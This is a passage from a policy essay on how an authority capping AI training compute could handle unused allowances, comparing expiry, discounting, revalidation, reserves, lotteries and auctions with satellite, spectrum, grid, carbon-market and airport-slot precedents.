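If unused units expire and can't be saved, holders can't stockpile them for one large burst of computation, but they have little reason to hold back spare units as the expiry date approaches. With a year-end expiry, a holder that can't sell its spare units will use them on 30 December for any job worth more than the electricity. Some of that computation will be wasted, and some will be real training that the firm has rushed to start, with less time for safety tests.

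The December rush is limited because a firm can use units only as fast as its chips allow. B's chips can perform 25 units in December, using about $1.75 million of electricity on the earlier assumption of a million chip-hours a unit. B would have to start in mid-March to use all 240, and total use in 2028 would then be 900 units, still below the cap. Saving the same units without a discount would bring use in 2030 to more than three times the cap, when algorithms would also be better. If the cap exists to limit risk, wasteful use in December is clearly less dangerous than saving without a discount, though an authority that is only sharing out a scarce machine would judge differently.

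Staggered expiry dates can spread out firms' last-minute runs. If the authority assigned firms to four cycles ending in different quarters, as RECLAIM did with two cycles, its auditors and outside safety testers would not have to handle every firm's runs at once. The authority would have to bar firms from using allowances from other cycles, because firms could otherwise use the overlap to save allowances for later.

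The next table compares the rules in a case where only B saves and B uses as much of its savings as it can in the year shown. Under the ceiling, a firm may save without a discount but may use no more than one and a half times the units it holds for the current year.

| Rule | Most that all firms could use in 2029 (cap 333) | Most in 2030 (cap 111) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | 573 | 351 |
| Expiry at the end of 2028 | 333 | 111 |
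| Expiry at the end of 2029 | 573 | 111 |
| Threefold yearly discount | 413 | 138 |
| Ceiling of 1.5 times current units | 383 | 128 |

One extra year of validity is enough to let use in 2029 exceed the cap by 72 per cent. A grace period of a few weeks would help firms whose training runs overshoot the end of the year, with much less risk.

If the authority applied the discount once a year, B's units would lose two-thirds of their value overnight on 31 December, giving B nearly as strong a reason to rush to use them as full expiry would. A discount of about 9 per cent a month adds up to the same threefold reduction over a year without a sudden drop. The authority would then need to issue allowances monthly too, so that holders did not lose units before they could use them.

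Discounting is also the fairest of these rules to a developer that stops for safety reasons. Suppose a firm with 300 units pauses for three months and has 75 left in December. Under strict expiry it loses them all, so it has a reason to resume early. Under discounting it has 25 units in 2029. If the authority has judged the rate of progress correctly, those 25 can train the same model as the 75 would have, so the firm has lost time but no capability. A firm that hoards units also gets 25 and gains nothing by waiting, though its rivals went without those units in the meantime.

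Discounting limits the total savings but doesn't stop one firm from collecting them all. In 2028 the firms and the new-entrant reserve left 340 units unused, which the threefold discount reduces to 38 by 2030. If holders could trade their savings, B might buy all 38 and use 71 units, more than twice its grant, on a single model. A ceiling on each firm's use would hold B to 50. The authority should count bought current-year units as well as granted ones when it sets each firm's ceiling, because otherwise D, which received no grant, could not use any units.

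## Making holders qualify again

Revalidation requires a holder to show again that it qualifies for its allowance. It deals with changes such as a data centre becoming insecure, or a company gaining an owner the authority would not have approved. An authority that relies only on expiry dates, discounts and ceilings may never learn of such changes, because these rules apply in the same way to every firm with the same number of units.

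Revalidation is good at finding holders that can't use their allowances, but poor at finding those that could but don't. A firm whose data centre has not been built would fail. Firm B, which used only 60 of its 300 units, would pass because it owns enough chips to use all 300 in a year, though a clawback would catch it. A developer that had halted a training run for safety reasons would also pass.

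### How a review works

Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to administer because everyone can prepare for them, but much can go wrong between dates. The authority can therefore also review a holder when it misses a milestone, changes owner or makes a major change to its system, such as moving it to a new site.

The evidence a holder has to provide should depend on what triggered the review. A new owner has to show who controls it and where its money comes from, while a firm that missed a milestone has to show that its chips and power are on the way. The authority then decides whether to confirm the allowance, attach conditions, reduce it or end it. If it could only confirm or end allowances, it would probably confirm nearly all of them, because closing a working data centre over a late document is hard to defend.

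If a holder must stop work during a four-month review, a firm that did nothing wrong loses a third of a year. If it may carry on as before, a firm that expects to fail will prolong the review by sending its papers late and incomplete. Under US law, most federal licences stay valid until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied in time. A compute authority could let existing work continue during the review but bar the holder from starting large new runs.

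### Satellites that must be in orbit

Satellite operators have to meet milestones of this kind. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, once let an operator secure frequencies for thousands of satellites if it kept one in place for 90 days within seven years of filing. In 2019, governments added requirements for large constellations in the ITU's Resolution 35. An operator must now have 10 per cent of its satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 per cent after five years and all of them after seven.

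An operator that misses a milestone must settle for a smaller constellation. The limit is ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, and the number itself at the third. For example, a company that files for 3,000 satellites and has 120 in orbit at the first milestone may keep a constellation of 1,200. If it has 480 in orbit at the second, the limit falls to 960, and if it has 800 at the third, the limit falls to 800.

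This avoids the sharp cutoff in the supercomputing and airport rules, because an operator just below 10 per cent loses only a little. Operators still have a strong incentive to launch, since each extra satellite at the first milestone preserves room for ten. A satellite counts even if it has no customers. The last milestone for the oldest filings falls in January 2028, so it is too early to know how much unused room the resolution will recover.

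The ITU's timetable would be far too slow for compute. It allows fourteen years between the filing and the last milestone, while a record of AI energy use is badly out of date after three. But the sliding limit would work well for a stock allowance, because the authority can count installed chips much as the ITU counts satellites.

### EchoStar's spectrum

Mobile spectrum offers a nearly finished case. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires licence holders to build networks by set dates, partly to stop them from holding spectrum without using it. When T-Mobile bought its rival Sprint in 2020, the Justice Department had DISH Network take over Sprint's prepaid phone business and some of its spectrum so that DISH could become a new national competitor. DISH later became part of EchoStar, a satellite company.

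DISH had promised that by 14 June 2025 its network would cover at least 70 per cent of the population in each licence area for two spectrum bands, according to Inside Towers' *DISH/EchoStar Spectrum Battle Intensifies*. PhoneArena's *FCC Chairman Carr uses his bully pulpit to threaten EchoStar* gives a target of 75 per cent for two other bands. In September 2024 the FCC gave EchoStar more time. Fierce Network's *EchoStar* reports that the FCC moved the June 2025 deadline to December 2026 for four blocks of spectrum, and the final construction deadline to June 2028. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, complained of a "backroom deal", and a small Vermont wireless company asked the FCC to reconsider.

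Carr became chairman under the next administration. On 9 May 2025, five weeks before the original deadline, he wrote to EchoStar and reopened the matter. One business day later, the FCC began reviewing the company's 2 GHz spectrum and asked whether to let other satellite operators use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights*. SpaceX, which wanted that spectrum, had been telling the FCC that EchoStar left much of it unused. EchoStar replied that it had met or exceeded all its commitments and that SpaceX was making up its own ways to measure a network, according to Fierce Network's *FCC questions EchoStar about how it's using 5G spectrum*.

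The FCC never ruled on who was right. Carr closed the investigation after EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion, according to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use*. A further sale to SpaceX brought the total to $42.6 billion. EchoStar says Carr had told it to sell or face losing its licences.

The threat did put some spectrum to use. Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026) reports that AT&T was using the 3.45 GHz licences under a lease before the sale closed in July 2026, because it already had equipment for that band. However, this band was not among the four blocks whose deadlines the FCC had moved. AT&T still has to build a network for the 600 MHz spectrum, which was among them. The FCC approved the sale on condition that AT&T build that network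 years sooner than the company had asked or the usual rules require.

SpaceX's purchase will take longer, and the company expects to complete it in November 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Holding off on $138 Million Interest Payment* (2026). The FCC (2026) waived the old duty to build a ground network and set new build-out conditions, which SpaceX can meet by satellite, on the ground or both. Meanwhile, EchoStar is dismantling the network it built and serving its customers mostly over AT&T's. Some spectrum that was in use in 2025 may therefore be idle for a time, and the fourth national network that the milestones were meant to produce will not exist.

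EchoStar kept most of the gain. It expected net proceeds of $20.25 billion from the AT&T sale alone. The government did not receive the purchase price, though it could have revoked the licences and auctioned them. Companies that owned the phone towers EchoStar used were left with unpaid contracts worth more than $9 billion, according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). The FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for such claims, and several EchoStar subsidiaries have since filed for bankruptcy.

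Revocation might have worked out worse, because EchoStar could have gone bankrupt and a court fight could have kept the spectrum idle for years. The Justice Department concluded that EchoStar could not have survived as a network operator in any case, and that the sales were the best available outcome for competition. But a holder that can sell at the full market price once the regulator loses patience has little to fear from missing a milestone. If a compute authority wants its milestones to deter hoarding, it should allow sales before the deadline and take the allowance back after it.

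The case also raises an awkward question about Carr's motive. *SpaceX Seen as Benefactor in FCC Probe of EchoStars 5G Buildout* (Communications Daily, 2025) quotes the analyst Walter Piecyk calling SpaceX EchoStar's "self-appointed buildout watchdog". A commentator for the Yale Journal on Regulation thought the spectrum dispute "casts a pall" over Carr's inquiry. Nobody has shown that Carr acted to help SpaceX, but one administration extended the deadlines, the next reopened them, and SpaceX, the rival that had complained, ended up with part of the spectrum.

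### Queues for the electricity grid

Electricity networks face the problem earlier, when developers hold places in a queue for connections they may never use. At the end of 2022, the US queues held more than 10,000 requests to connect power stations and batteries, totalling over 2,000 gigawatts of capacity. A place cost little, so developers often applied at several sites and waited to see which would be cheapest. Each time a developer withdrew a project, engineers had to redo their studies for the projects behind it.

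In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, responded with Order No. 2023. Network operators now study projects in clusters. A developer must control 90 per cent of its site when it applies and all of it before the last study. It must also pay a deposit that grows as the project advances, and it may forfeit money if it withdraws.

| Stage | Readiness deposit | Penalty for withdrawing |
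|---|---|---|
| First cluster study | Twice the study deposit | Twice the study costs |
| Repeat of the cluster study | 5% of grid upgrade costs | 5% of grid upgrade costs |
| Final study of the project | 10% | 10% |
| After the connection agreement | 20% | 20% |

The penalty applies only if the withdrawal harms other projects, and not if a new study has sharply raised the developer's own costs. This is sensible, because a developer that learns its project is bad should leave. The rising scale also encourages developers to withdraw weak projects early. But late in the process, the penalty gives a developer a reason to stay and hope the project works out.

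Britain has relied more on proof that a project is ready. Its queue for grid connections had grown to over 700 gigawatts, so the system operator asked projects to show land rights and progress with planning permission, and checked whether power stations and batteries fitted the government's energy plans. By December 2025 it had given priority to projects totalling fewer than 300 gigawatts. The check against energy plans did not restrict data centres in the same way. Requests from large electricity users, many of them data centres, had roughly tripled in the year to mid-2025.

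A 2025 Texas law requires a new electricity customer of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls its site, and disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to drop this one. The disclosure costs an honest firm almost nothing and addresses duplicate requests more directly than a deposit does.

Each of these tests has a different weakness. Proof of land removes projects that have no site, but a developer can buy an option on a field cheaply. Proof of finance is harder to fake, but it favours large companies. Deposits make speculation expensive, but fixed amounts are a heavier burden on small projects. Under Order No. 2023, a 40-megawatt project pays a study deposit of $75,000 ($1,875 a megawatt), while a 1,000-megawatt project pays $250,000 ($250 a megawatt).

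For compute, the nearest equivalents to land are a signed grid connection and a firm order for chips. A withdrawal penalty would be a mistake, at least for holders that return units early. The authority wants a paused developer to return the units it won't need, and a penalty would encourage it to keep them. A deposit refunded when the holder uses or returns its units would put pressure on hoarders without discouraging returns.

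### AI rules for firms already in business

Two sets of AI rules already distinguish between existing and new operators, though neither allocates shares of a cap. The gentler of the two, Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, exempts most high-risk systems (such as software that ranks job applicants) from the high-risk duties if they are on the market before those duties begin. The exemption ends if a system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if they don't change. In 2026 the EU postponed both the duties and the cut-off for the exemption, which gives companies longer to bring exempt systems to market.

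The Act gives providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2027 to comply if the models were released before 2 August 2025. A fixed date suits compute better than an exemption that lasts until the design changes. Under such an exemption, a firm could avoid review by keeping an old system in service, while a firm that replaced its system with a safer one would have to qualify again.

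The United States chose a much shorter deadline in November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also closed another route to advanced chips for Chinese companies, which could not buy the best American chips but had been renting them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. ChinaTalk puts this threshold at about 760 H100s.

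Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to such customers before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that filing an application by then is not enough. It adds that the clause does not define "significant volume", so an operator near the 12 million threshold can't be sure whether the clause applies to it.

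An operator could therefore apply on the first day and still miss the deadline because BIS was slow. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, although its processing times have risen steeply, and it will judge them case by case with no stated factors. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China was more specific. One of its conditions limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sent to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). An applicant can check a condition like that before applying.

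Existing operators also can't be sure whether their past conduct was legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS considers renting computing power to Chinese firms to have been illegal since 2023. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computational capacity. An operator that applies for a licence may therefore be giving BIS evidence of what BIS considers a past offence. A compute authority that wants candid applications should promise not to use them to punish conduct it had previously allowed.

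BIS can enforce the rule without seizing chips, by threatening an operator's future supplies. An operator without a licence keeps its hardware and can rent it to other customers. The threat matters much less to a company that plans to leave the business than to one that wants the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a change of use can itself require a licence. An operator that lawfully imported its chips for other customers needs one if it later gives Chinese firms more than the permitted amount of compute, even if the chips never move.

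### Permits weighted by risk

In the rules above, the authority either lets a holder continue or restricts it. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes something more gradual. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs in each period and auction tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier:

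permits needed = m × C

Here C is the computation in the run and m is the risk multiplier. Christoph gives no values for m, so the ones used here are illustrative. With m at 1, a run of 200 units needs 200 permits. A developer with strong safeguards might have m at 0.8 and need 160, while one with weak safeguards might have m at 1.5 and need 300. At $1 million a permit, the weaker safeguards would cost $140 million more in permits, so a developer could profit from spending a good deal on security and testing.

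Christoph compares this to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans. An advantage of this form of revalidation is that a poor result reduces how much computation the allowance covers but doesn't end the allowance. A company with 300 permits and an m of 1.5 can still perform 200 units of computation. If it improves its safeguards, it can do more without asking for a larger allowance.

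The cap then limits risk-weighted computation rather than total computation. If the average multiplier fell from 1 to 0.8, a cap of 1,000 permits would allow 1,250 units of computation. That is reasonable if developers have become safer. But developers will press for low multipliers, and if evaluators gradually become more generous, the amount of computation allowed will rise without any public decision. The authority could prevent this by fixing the average multiplier across all developers at 1. One firm's improvement would then slightly raise the others' permit requirements.

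Risk weights can also cause a clawback to penalise a firm for becoming safer. Firm A used 450 of its 500 units, or 90 per cent. If its safeguards earned it a multiplier of 0.8, the same computation would use only 360 permits, or 72 per cent, and A would fail an 80 per cent use test. The authority should therefore leave permits freed by a lower multiplier out of the use test.

The timing of evaluations is harder to settle, because some dangers appear only during training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 200 units with the multiplier m at 1, and evaluators find a dangerous capability after 120 units. If they raise m to 1.5 for only the remaining 80 units, the run needs 240 permits. If they apply the higher multiplier to the whole run, it needs 300. Under the first rule, the developer would need only 200 permits if evaluators didn't test the model until the end, so the authority would have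 to set the testing points before training starts.

### A review for compute allowances

A compute authority could fairly easily combine the sounder parts of these schemes by reviewing each large holder every two years and after certain events.

| Trigger | Main evidence | What the holder may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Two years since the last review | Security audit, list of owners, working chips and power | Use its whole allowance |
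| Milestone for installing chips missed | Chip orders, grid connection date, or test results if it paused for safety | Use installed chips, with the rest of the allowance frozen |
| Change of owner | Who controls the new owner and how it is financed | Continue existing work but start no large runs |
| New site, or a model above a set level of capability | Outside evaluation of the change | Continue everything except the part that changed |

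The milestone could follow the ITU's sliding limit. Suppose a new firm receives 200 units a year and must have enough chips for half of them after twelve months. If its chips can provide only 70 units a year, it keeps 140 and the authority recovers 60. The firm could try to keep more by installing chips it doesn't need, just as a satellite operator could launch satellites it doesn't need. But if a unit is a million chip-hours, as before, one more unit of yearly capacity takes about 114 chips, which cost about $4.6 million at $40,000 each. By comparison, padding a use test by one unit costs only about $70,000 in electricity.

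A firm might borrow chips for the inspection, so the authority should count only chips that the firm owns or leases for at least a year. Firm B has enough chips to meet the milestone, so the authority would still need a clawback.

A full review would cost small holders the most relative to their size. Suppose it costs $500,000 in audits and lawyers, and renting a chip costs $2 an hour, which makes one unit of computation worth about $2 million. Firm B would pay less than 0.1% of the $600 million its 300 units are worth, while a start-up with one unit would pay a quarter of its allowance's value. Holders with fewer than, say, five units could leave too little idle to have much effect on the cap, so a signed declaration with occasional spot checks should be enough for them. The authority would have to count all companies under one owner together, or large firms would split themselves into small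 ones to avoid the full review.

Any deposit should be proportional to the allowance, with no minimum. Even then, a start-up pays more to borrow the money than a large company does. The authority could accept a guarantee from a bank or an investor instead, but a firm that could get neither might still lose an allowance it would have used because it couldn't raise the deposit.

Political favour is harder to remove, because a review requires judgement, which can be swayed by pressure. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rental rule at all, given President Trump's support for Nvidia's chief executive. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how broadly BIS reads its exemption for systems that recommend videos or products. DayOne, which runs two large data centres in Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance,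 the owner of TikTok. Under a broad reading, much of that business may continue without a licence.

A compute authority could make such pressure harder to apply by publishing its criteria before the first review and giving written reasons for each decision. If the authority misses its own deadline, the holder should be able to continue existing work. A new government should not be able to reopen an extension granted by an earlier one unless new facts emerge, such as false evidence in the application. The drawback of these limits is that officials may one day face a danger that no published criterion covers. They could keep an emergency power to stop a dangerous run, provided that using it does not also transfer the holder's allowance to someone else.

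Rivals should still be able to report idle allowances, because they often know more about a competitor's data centres than officials do. SpaceX's complaint may have been accurate as well as self-interested. But a firm that complains should have no better claim than anyone else to the units the authority recovers, and officials should check its evidence themselves before opening a review.

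## What to do with reclaimed allowances

An authority that takes units back through a clawback or a review must decide what to do with them. In the clawback example, Firm B lost 69 of its 300 units at the November checkpoint, with eight months of the programme year left. The authority can cancel those units, which lowers the cap from 1,000 to 931, or pass them to another firm.

### Cancelling or reusing

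B was going to use only 60 units, so cancelling its 69 idle ones reduces computation only if B would later have used, saved or sold them. Reuse changes this year's total by an amount that depends on who gets the units. The table assumes that D receives the new-entrant reserve of 50 units in every case.

| What happens to B's 69 units | Cap | Available to D | Expected total use |
|---|---|---|---|
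| Cancelled | 931 | 50 | 710 |
| Shared between A and C | 1,000 | 50 | 710 to 726 |
| Added to the reserve for D | 1,000 | 119 | 779 |

If the cap is only a way to share a public machine, the last option is the best. But under a cap meant to limit risk or energy use, it allows 69 units of computation that would not otherwise have happened. If a unit is a million chip-hours, as before, the extra computation would use about 48 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

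Supporters of reuse can reply that if the authority has judged 1,000 units a year to be acceptable, stopping at 710 gives up useful work for no reason. This is a good argument if the authority expected firms to use the whole cap when it chose the number. But an authority that wants about 700 units of use, and knows that firms leave 30 per cent idle, might set the cap at 1,000. If it later reallocates the idle units, use can rise by 300 units without anyone having decided to allow more. The authority should therefore choose the cap and the reuse rule together. A cap of 700 that firms fill allows as much computation as a cap of 1,000 with 30 per cent idle, and more of it probably goes to firms that have a good use for it.

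The reply also treats all units as equally dangerous. If B stopped because its test results were alarming, and D does little testing, moving units from B to D adds more risk than one would expect from the number of units.

Caps also tend to be negotiated, so a cap may have been wrong from the start. If it was too high, leftover allowances can make the excess much larger, as projections for Europe's carbon market show. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German environmental research institute Oeko-Institut, assesses the European Commission's July 2026 reform proposal. It estimates that 7.3 billion allowances could be available for 2031 to 2040, 35 per cent more than the 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions consistent with the EU's 2040 climate target. About 1.6 billion of those allowances would be left over from earlier years, held partly by firms and partly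 in official reserves. Without them, the excess would be about 6 per cent. The 35 per cent is an upper limit, because the Market Stability Reserve would hold some allowances back.

Cancellation has a serious drawback, however. If B was hoarding units to keep D out of the market, cancelling them achieves B's aim, because D still can't have them. It also raises A's share of the cap from 50 to almost 54 per cent without A doing anything. An authority worried about risk should still cancel by default, at least until it has a few years of audited figures and can say what total it wants. But it then has to make room for entrants another way, such as through a larger reserve in the following year's cap.

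It also has to specify how long a cancellation lasts. If it cancels only this year's units, the cap returns to 1,000 in July and B gets its 300 units again.

### Formula, queue or lottery

The quickest way to reuse the units is to share them among the other holders in proportion to their allowances. The authority needs only its own register and could do it in a day. A would get about 53 of the 69 units and C about 16. But A already has 50 units it doesn't need, so most of the reclaimed units would go unused again, and D would get nothing. The authority could exclude holders with spare units, in which case all 69 would go to C, but A would then have a reason to run pointless jobs to hide its surplus.

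A queue is almost as quick, provided firms have applied in advance. D would get the units if it was first in line. But firms join early and ask for more than they need, as grid operators found. A queue also favours firms that can prepare an application before others have heard of the offer.

The European Commission has proposed distributing part of the support from its new Industrial Decarbonisation Bank on a first-come, first-served basis. According to its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), 400 million allowances would fund an estimated €30 billion of this support between 2028 and 2030. Lower-income member states would have guaranteed access, which suggests that the Commission expects companies from richer countries to be first in line. From 2031, a second phase with another 400 million allowances would use competitive bidding, according to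 Graichen and colleagues. The Commission seems to want speed at first and better selection later, but neither phase has produced results yet.

D may be near the front of the queue before its chips have arrived. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, handles a similar case by reserving grid capacity for a project that isn't ready for the main queue. Its *Reservation for Network Services Procurement* says that the project "effectively has a place" in that queue, and that NESO reviews each reservation at least once a year. A year would be too long for compute, because the units would expire while the authority held them. A reservation of two or three months, backed by a chip order with a delivery date, would be more sensible.

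A lottery gives small firms the same chance as large ones and gives firms no reason to lobby officials. But if ten firms enter a single draw for all 69 units, D has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the winner may not have the chips to use them. A large firm can improve its odds by entering through several subsidiaries. If winners may sell their units, people with no interest in AI will enter too, because the prize is worth $69 million at $1 million a unit. A lottery works reasonably well for distributing small, equal lots among firms that have already passed a review, but poorly for assembling enough units for one large training run.

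### Merit review

Under merit review, a panel ranks proposals and gives the units to the best, as public supercomputing centres do with research projects. Only this method lets the authority choose what the computation is for. Under a cap meant to limit risk, the authority could reserve reclaimed units for safety testing, or for medical research with existing models. Universities and small firms could win units they could not afford to buy.

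Applicants who write good proposals and know what the panel likes gain the most, and they are often established institutions. Applicants can also promise safety research and then train something else. The authority can limit this by releasing units in stages and checking the logs before each release. The panel will still struggle to tell research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, since much work does both.

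Merit review is also slow, which leaves less time to use reclaimed units before they expire. To use 69 million chip-hours between 1 November and 30 June, D needs about 12,000 chips running continuously. If the panel takes three months, D needs about 19,000. Airports have the same problem with slots that airlines hand back too late for anyone else to use. The authority can avoid most of the delay by having the panel rank proposals before the November checkpoint, so that units go to the next project on the list on the day they are reclaimed.

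### New-entrant reserves

Adding B's 69 units to the reserve of 50 gives 119, one short of the 120 that D wants. D could make its training run slightly smaller. But the size of any pool filled by clawbacks depends on how badly other firms have planned, so an entrant can't know in September what it will be able to train in November.

The EU has run a reserve of this kind for its free carbon allowances for years, and the usual problem has been too little demand. The reserve for 2013 to 2020 started with 480.2 million allowances. By January 2017, halfway through that period, the Commission had set aside 114.1 million of them for 527 installations, and 76.2 per cent remained available, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes status update New Entrants' Reserve* (2017). These figures overstate entry, because existing plants that expanded could also draw on the reserve.

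The next reserve opened in 2021 with 331.3 million allowances, including 200 million from the Market Stability Reserve, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024). It seems to have grown since. *Getting the balance right* (Cludius and Graichen, 2026) describes a reform scenario in which it still contains 474 million after returning the 200 million. One likely reason is that the Commission also uses the reserve to adjust free allocation when plants close, so allowances accumulate there as industry shrinks.

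These figures are a poor guide to how many AI firms would want units, because a new AI company can rent chips, whereas a new steelworks needs years and a great deal of capital. But they do show that governments find other uses for a reserve that stays full. By May 2026 there was a push to auction part of the EU reserve to help pay for the industrial bank. Under existing law, the 200 million allowances return to the Market Stability Reserve if nobody has used them by the end of 2030. The Commission's July proposal would leave them in the new-entrant reserve, according to Graichen and colleagues. The British reserve has about 20.7 million allowances, and the law explicitly lets the government auction them even if that exhausts the reserve early, according to Better Regulation's *Article 34G New entrants' reserve* (2025).

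An authority that wants to keep a compute reserve for new entrants should decide in advance what happens to units that none of them claim. If the cap on compute is meant to limit risk, unclaimed units should lapse at the end of the year. The authority should also treat all companies under one owner as a single company when it decides who is new. Otherwise, an existing company could set up a subsidiary and apply for the reserve.

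### The airport slot pool

Airports offer better evidence on whether entrants with priority become real competitors. New slots, returned slots and slots that airlines have not used enough go into a pool, and new entrants get priority for half of it (European Commission, 2011). A new entrant is roughly an airline that would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day if it received the one it requested, so a large airline can qualify.

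The European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012) gives averages for the second half of the 2000s, though the exact years differ by airport:

| Airport | New entrants' share of pool slots | New entrants' share of all slots |
|---|---|---|
| London Heathrow | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Paris Orly | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| Frankfurt | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| London Gatwick | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| Dublin | 9.1% | 1.5% |

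At Heathrow, entrants got almost exactly their half of the slot pool, but the pool held less than 1 per cent of the airport's slots. Incumbents kept nearly all their slots by using them, so there was little to hand out at the airport where entrants most needed help. At less crowded airports, airlines could get slots without claiming priority. A compute scheme could easily have the same problem, because units will be most valuable when every firm is using its allowance and there is almost nothing to reclaim.

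The entrants that did get into Heathrow had to take poor times. The Brazilian airline TAM used the rule in 2006 to start a daily São Paulo flight competing with British Airways, and the route was still running when the Commission reported. TAM's later Rio service had to leave Brazil around midnight to land after 1 p.m. Air New Zealand's flight from Hong Kong arrived at 1.35 p.m., while most of its rivals landed around 6 a.m.

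Orly shows what the rule does over a longer period. From 2002 to 2010, easyJet, which was trying to challenge Air France in Paris, received 14 per cent of the pool slots. Airlines that later went bankrupt or lost their licences received 29 per cent. The recipients other than easyJet and the Air France group, including those that later failed, got enough slots for an average of 2.2 flights a day each. In 2010 Air France and its subsidiaries still had 52 per cent of the market at the airport. These figures include pool slots that went to airlines without priority, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule. Still, eight years of allocations produced only one substantial challenger, along with some very small operators.

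The definition of a new entrant helps to explain this, because an airline with two daily return flights is about to lose its priority. The rule therefore helps airlines enter an airport but not expand there. ACI Europe, which represents airports, argues that applying the rule strictly can also hinder the best use of scarce capacity, and suggests letting member states opt out. Airports have a commercial interest in fuller and larger planes, but the Orly figures partly support its complaint.

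Airlines also turn slots down when they can't get a usable set. An airline that wants three daily return flights may not want the afternoon slots without the morning ones. Slot coordinators told European Commission officials that this was one reason many requests at Gatwick failed, even though entrants were getting far less than half of the pool.

Training runs are similar. A developer that needs 120 units for a run may have no use for 12, so dividing the 119 units among ten start-ups could leave all of them unable to train anything of interest. It would be better to make a few grants, each large enough for a firm to compete, and to let a firm keep its priority until it holds, say, 10 per cent of the cap. The authority would then be relying on fewer firms, and some will fail, as the airlines at Orly did. The failed firms' units should return to the pool rather than go to creditors.

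### Auctions

An auction takes only weeks if the authority holds it on a fixed date after each checkpoint. Firms submit sealed bids stating how many units they want and the price they offer per unit, and the authority accepts the highest bids until the units run out. All winners can pay the lowest accepted bid. Suppose C bids $1.5 million each for 20 units, D bids $1.2 million each for 69 and A bids $900,000 each for 30. C gets 20 and D gets 49, both at $1.2 million each, and the authority collects about $83 million. D now has 99 units, including the reserve.

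The authority can also set a minimum price to help decide how many reclaimed units to cancel and how many to sell. If it estimates that each extra unit of computation does $1 million of expected harm, it can refuse bids below $1 million and cancel whatever it doesn't sell. Nobody can estimate that harm with much confidence, but setting a minimum price makes the authority state its guess, and a firm with only trivial uses for the units won't pay that much.

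The danger is that the firm with the most to lose from competition will bid highest. Suppose D would earn $80 million from the 69 units, while A would lose $100 million in profit if D got them. A will outbid D and can then leave the units idle. This can easily happen because competition lowers prices, so an entrant may reduce the incumbent's profit by more than the entrant earns.

A limit on each holder's share deals with this more reliably than a use test, which A could pass by running pointless jobs. If no firm may buy units that would take it above 40 per cent of the cap, A can't bid, because it already holds half. The limit should apply only to purchases, so that a firm doesn't breach it when the authority cancels other firms' units. B needs a separate rule, because buying back all 69 units would bring it only to 30 per cent. Unless the authority bars B from that auction, B can pay to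 get its units back and go on hoarding them.

Resale rules should depend on what the firm paid for its units. A firm that paid full price has no windfall to collect by reselling, and letting it sell to any firm below the share limit helps if its plans change. An entrant that got units free could immediately sell them to an incumbent, so the authority should allow free units to be returned to the pool but not sold, at least for the first year or two.

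Bornstein and Bedi would object to that, since they count on such sales to keep start-ups in business and pay for more hardware. The money would help, but a start-up that depends on selling allowances to its largest rivals gives them the computation it was supposed to use to compete. If the aim is to support small firms, a grant would do so without increasing the incumbents' share of compute.

Even with a share limit, C may outbid D because it can borrow more cheaply. The authority could let entrants pay in instalments or give them a discount that they would have to repay if they sold the units. If the authority mainly wants new competitors, reserving units for a few large grants is more direct. An auction is better for finding a paying user quickly when the authority doesn't mind who gets the units.

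### Where the money could go

Paying the proceeds to B would remove most of the penalty for leaving units idle, as selling its spectrum did for EchoStar. The other possible recipients are the treasury, a fund for a related purpose, and the public.

The EU has mostly divided its revenue from carbon allowances between national treasuries and dedicated funds. Companies buy about 57 per cent of allowances at auction, which raised around €43 billion in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. The European Commission puts total revenue since 2013 at more than €270 billion, with about three-quarters going to member states. Since 2023, member states have had to spend their share on climate and energy projects. The rest goes to EU funds that support new technology and help poorer countries modernise their energy systems. A compute authority could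 likewise spend its revenue on safety research, independent testing of models or public computing centres, though any new public centre would need units under the cap.

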